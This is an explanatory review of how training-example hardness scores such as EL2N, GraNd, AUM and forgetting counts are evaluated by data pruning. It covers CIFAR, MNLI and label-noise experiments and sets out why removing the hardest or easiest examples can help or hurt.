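Most papers that use hardness scores evaluate them by data pruning, without checking the flagged examples. Researchers score every training example, remove a share of the dataset in order of score and train a new network on the rest. They then compare its test accuracy with that of a network trained on the full dataset and one trained on a random subset the same size as the pruned one. This works on any dataset because researchers don't need to know which labels are wrong. But the result is a single accuracy figure that combines the effects of removing every type of example.

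### Removing the easiest images

Paul and colleagues designed GraNd and EL2N to choose which training examples to remove. They removed the images with the lowest scores and trained four new networks on the rest. Using EL2N scores from epoch 20, they could remove half of CIFAR-10 without losing test accuracy, and a quarter of CIFAR-100 while losing at most about one percentage point. Removing images by GraNd score also gave higher accuracy than removing them at random, once the scoring networks had trained for a few epochs.

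Every network received the same number of weight updates regardless of the size of its dataset, so a network trained on half the images saw each one twice as often. The results therefore show which images a network needs, but the pruned runs took as much computation as the full ones.

Kirsch replicated the EL2N results at epoch 20. The good results originally reported for GraNd scores computed before training came from a software bug. Kirsch found that these scores closely track the norm of an image's pixel values, and that removing images by either the scores or the norm works no better than removing them at random.

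Paul and colleagues also tried three scores that ignore the label, and none did much better than random removal. This is weaker evidence for using the label than it seems, because one of the scores measures how far the network's probabilities are from an equal spread over the classes. Confident predictions score highest, so keeping the top half of images by this score keeps mostly easy ones.

### Removing the hardest examples too

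The best training subset can leave out the highest-scoring examples. Paul and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 by EL2N and trained on a window of 40% of the images, which they moved step by step from the easy end to the hard end. Accuracy rose as the window moved towards harder images but fell when it reached the very hardest. The best window left out roughly the 500 hardest images, and it left out more when they shuffled the labels of a random 10% of the images.

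The result with shuffled labels shows that wrong labels are concentrated at the top of the EL2N ranking. The result with the original labels is harder to interpret, because only about 0.5% of CIFAR-10's labels are wrong, or roughly 250 in the training set, so at least half of those 500 images probably had correct labels. Paul and colleagues describe the highest-scoring images as blurry, taken from strange angles or set against unexpected backgrounds. With a window of 50% instead of 40%, leaving out the hardest images of the original dataset no longer helped.

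Fayyaz and colleagues ran similar tests with BERT on two text datasets, AG's News and MNLI. MNLI has about 393,000 sentence pairs and the same three-way task as SNLI. They scored the examples after one epoch and kept those with the highest GraNd or EL2N. On AG's News, even small subsets chosen this way beat random ones. On MNLI, the chosen subsets did worse than random ones until they contained about 60% of the data. No subset of either dataset did as well as the full dataset.

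They then kept the top 70% and deleted the highest-scoring examples from it, which at first raised accuracy on both datasets. On MNLI, deleting the top 4% and training on the remaining 66% gave higher accuracy than training on everything. On AG's News, training on 67% of the data did about as well as training on the full dataset. It seems worth dropping a few percent of the highest-scoring examples as well, though the right share depends on the dataset.

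Fayyaz and colleagues tried several values, and 4% did best on the same validation examples they used to report accuracy, so part of the gain may be luck. Some of the deleted pairs were certainly mislabelled. In one of the three highest-scoring MNLI pairs, the first sentence describes someone as very fortunate and the second describes them as very unfortunate, yet the second is labelled as following from the first. But nobody counted how many of the almost 16,000 deleted pairs (4% of MNLI) had wrong labels.

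### Why keeping only the hardest examples fails

Removing easy examples works up to a point, but removing too many sharply lowers accuracy. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates*, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table gives test accuracy in percent, compared with 95.2% for training on the full dataset.

| What they kept | 30% removed | 50% removed | 70% removed | 80% removed | 90% removed |
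|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | 94.3 | 93.4 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 79.0 |
| Hardest by EL2N | 95.4 | 94.6 | 87.5 | 70.3 | 22.3 |
| Hardest by forgetting count | 95.4 | 95.3 | 90.6 | 62.7 | 34.0 |
| Hardest by AUM | 95.1 | 95.3 | 91.4 | 57.8 | 28.1 |
| Coverage-centric selection, AUM | 95.3 | 94.9 | 93.0 | 90.9 | 86.1 |

Zheng and colleagues explain the collapse by coverage. Easy images tend to come from dense regions of the data, where most test images also lie. A small subset of only hard images leaves typical test images with no similar training image. To measure this, they took the distance from each test image $x$ to the nearest image in the subset $S$ and averaged it over the test set:

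$$\text{AUC}_{pr}(S) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\min_{x'\in S} d(x', x)\right]$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the features that a fully trained network computes for two images. With 30% of the data removed, the average distance was about 0.50 both for random images and for the hardest images by AUM. With 90% removed, it was 0.59 for random images and 0.65 for the hardest.

Coverage by this measure can't be the whole explanation, and what the network learns from the kept images must matter too. The hardest 20% of images by AUM had an average distance of 0.586, and a random 10% had 0.589, so the two subsets covered the test set about equally well. Yet the random subset, at half the size, gave an accuracy of 79.0%, compared with 57.8% for the hardest images.

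Coverage-centric selection changes which images to keep:

1. Remove a chosen share of the hardest images.
2. Divide the range of the remaining scores into 50 bands of equal width.
3. Draw the same number of images at random from each band. If a band has too few, take all of them and share the shortfall among the other bands.

With the forgetting count as the score and 90% of the data removed, drawing from bands without first removing the hardest images gave 59.4%. Removing the hardest images without using bands gave 80.6%, and doing both gave 85.7%. Zheng and colleagues had to search for the best share of hardest images to remove for every dataset and pruning rate, which takes many training runs.

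For CIFAR-10, they dropped none of the hardest examples when removing 30% or 50% of the data, the hardest 10% when removing 70% or 80%, and the hardest 30% when removing 90%. The hardest 30% of CIFAR-10 is 15,000 images, and only about 250 of the training labels are wrong. Nearly all of these images therefore had correct labels, and dropping them still improved accuracy because typical images were more useful in a training set of only 5,000. So a rise in accuracy after removing the hardest examples is not evidence that they were mislabelled.

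### Pruning data that contain wrong labels

Removing easy examples from a dataset with many label errors raises the share of errors in the rest. If 10% of the labels are wrong and all the mislabelled examples rank among the hardest, removing the easiest half of the dataset raises the error rate to 20%, and removing the easiest three quarters raises it to 40%.

In *Data Pruning*, Freese and Theunissen (2026) tested EL2N and the forgetting count on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and an artificial dataset. With clean labels, both scores beat random removal on CIFAR-10 by only about two percentage points when 40% of the images were removed. With 30% of the labels randomly wrong, removing the easiest images first made accuracy collapse, while removing the hardest first raised it initially. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, removing the hardest images first by EL2N did about as well as an ideal ranking that removes every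 wrong label before any correct one. Choosing which end of the ranking to remove therefore requires knowing roughly how many labels are wrong.

*Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (Horváth, Sintorn and Singh, 2026) provides the clearest comparison because it also reports what each kept subset contained. Horváth, Sintorn and Singh kept a quarter of CIFAR-10 and trained a 19-layer network on it. The two columns for human errors use CIFAR-10N, the relabelled version of CIFAR-10.

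| What they kept | Original labels | 10% random errors | 9% human errors | 40% human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | 87.8% | 81.8% | 83.4% | 62.3% |
| Highest EL2N (hardest) | 83.6% | 27.5% | 48.0% | 5.4% |
| Highest AUM (easiest) | 80.6% | 82.9% | 78.2% | 76.9% |
| Middle loss rank | 86.4% | 87.1% | 86.5% | 66.8% |

The last row shows their own method, which ranks the images by loss in each of three small networks, averages the ranks and keeps the images closest to the middle.

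EL2N was good at finding the human errors, with an AUROC of 0.92 at both error rates. In the 9% column, 31% of the images it kept had wrong labels. These were about 3,900 of the dataset's 4,500 wrong labels, so rechecking this quarter of the images would have found 87% of the errors. Accuracy was only 48% because the model was trained on the kept images, including these errors.

AUM shows the reverse. With 9% of labels wrong through human error, the quarter of the images it kept contained almost no wrong labels. But training on them gave accuracy 5.2 points lower than training on random images, because nearly all the kept images were easy.

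Horváth and colleagues proved that keeping the highest-scoring examples must work badly if the score is a good detector of wrong labels. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong and 250 examples are kept. A random 250 would contain about 25 errors and 225 correct examples, leaving 75 errors outside. If the 250 highest-scoring examples had the same mix, each of the 225 correct examples would rank above each of the 75 errors. Then 16,875 of the 90,000 pairs, or 19%, would be in the wrong order, so the score's AUROC could be at most 0.81. A score with a higher AUROC must therefore put more than 25 errors in the kept quarter, which is worse than random selection. In general, if $a$ is the share of data kept, the AUROC threshold is $1-a(1-a)$, whatever the error rate.

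### Moving data from easy classes to hard ones

Resampling changes how many examples each class has. Pukowski and Osmani averaged AUM within each class of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and gave the hard classes, those with a low average, more images while keeping the total the same. If cats had an average AUM of 2 and ships 4, the new dataset would have twice as many cats as ships. They shrank the easy classes by removing their easiest images and enlarged the hard classes by copying or blending existing images.

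This had almost no effect. On CIFAR-10, recall on the hard classes (the share of their test images that the network classifies correctly) rose by at most a quarter of a percentage point, and most changes were within the variation between runs. Making the classes more unequal did not help, nor did first removing the 552 CIFAR-100 images with the lowest AUM.

Pukowski and Osmani attribute most of the failure to the copies and blends, which add little that the network has not already seen. The failure therefore does not show that AUM ranks the images wrongly. A pruning experiment supports their explanation. Removing 70% of CIFAR-10 by ranking all images together takes more from easy classes than from hard ones. Compared with removing 70% of every class, this raised accuracy by 3 points and cut the recall gap between classes from 0.35 to 0.1.

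Looking at the images gave more direct evidence about detection. Among the 30 CIFAR-100 images with the lowest AUM, Pukowski and Osmani found four pairs of identical images with different labels. Both copies in each pair had a low AUM, so the score could not be used to identify the correct label. Deleting the lowest-scoring images would have removed the correctly labelled copy along with the mislabelled one.

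### One score, two datasets, opposite results

*An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) warns against using EL2N alone to find wrong labels, because ambiguous but correctly labelled examples can also score high. An invented pruning test illustrates the problem with two datasets of 10,000 photographs each. One comes from web searches and has many wrong labels. The other has labels that people checked and many photographs of rare animals. The score puts all the unusual photographs in each dataset in its top 5%, and the user deletes those 500 from each.

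In a hypothetical example, deleting 450 errors raises accuracy on ordinary test pictures by 0.9 percentage points, and deleting 50 raises it by 0.1. Deleting all the rare training pictures cuts accuracy on rare test pictures from 80% to 40%. Each test set has the same share of rare pictures as its training set.

| | Web photographs | Checked photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels among the 500 | 450 | 50 |
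| Rare valid pictures among the 500 | 50 | 450 |
| Share of rare pictures in the test set | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Effect of deleting the errors | +0.9 points | +0.1 points |
| Effect of deleting the rare pictures | −0.2 points | −1.8 points |
| Change in test accuracy | +0.7 points | −1.7 points |

The score found unusual pictures equally well in both datasets. A researcher who tested it on only one of them would report that it finds bad data if they used the web photographs, or valuable data if they used the checked photographs.

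The outcome also depends on the test set. If the test set for the checked photographs contained no rare pictures, accuracy would rise by 0.1 points and the deletion would look harmless. Pukowski and Lu (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Hard Samples on Accuracy Reveals In-class Data Imbalance*, found that overall accuracy can fail to reflect such effects in real data. They identified hard images differently, by whether a network misclassified them when the images of their class were grouped most tightly during training. Removing hard training images reduced accuracy mainly on hard test images. On MNIST, about one image in 14 was hard. Adding 5,000 hard training images raised accuracy on the hard test images from 17% to 24%, but a gain of that size adds only half a point to overall accuracy if the test set has the same share of hard images.

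### Discarding redundant data

Pruning experiments do support using these scores for the more modest purpose of removing redundant images. Zheng and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 without the easiest 30% of images, as ranked by EL2N, AUM or the forgetting count, and reached 95.1% to 95.4% accuracy, about the same as with the full dataset. Any of the three scores can serve this purpose, and they don't have to separate wrong labels from rare valid images, because both stay in the dataset.

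The scores don't have to rank the easy images precisely either. Pukowski and Osmani averaged the forgetting count over eight networks and found 4,163 CIFAR-10 images that no network had forgotten and 3,430 that just one network had forgotten once. Removing the easiest 5,000 therefore meant choosing 837 of those 3,430 at random. The choice probably matters little, since the network has plenty of similar images left.

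The benefit over random removal is small, however. Zheng and colleagues reached 94.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after removing 30% of the images at random, and using any of the three scores instead added only about one percentage point. On ImageNet at the same rate, the gain was at most 0.4 points in single runs, and every subset did worse than the full dataset. Random removal lowers accuracy so little at this pruning rate that a test can hardly distinguish a good hardness score from a mediocre one.
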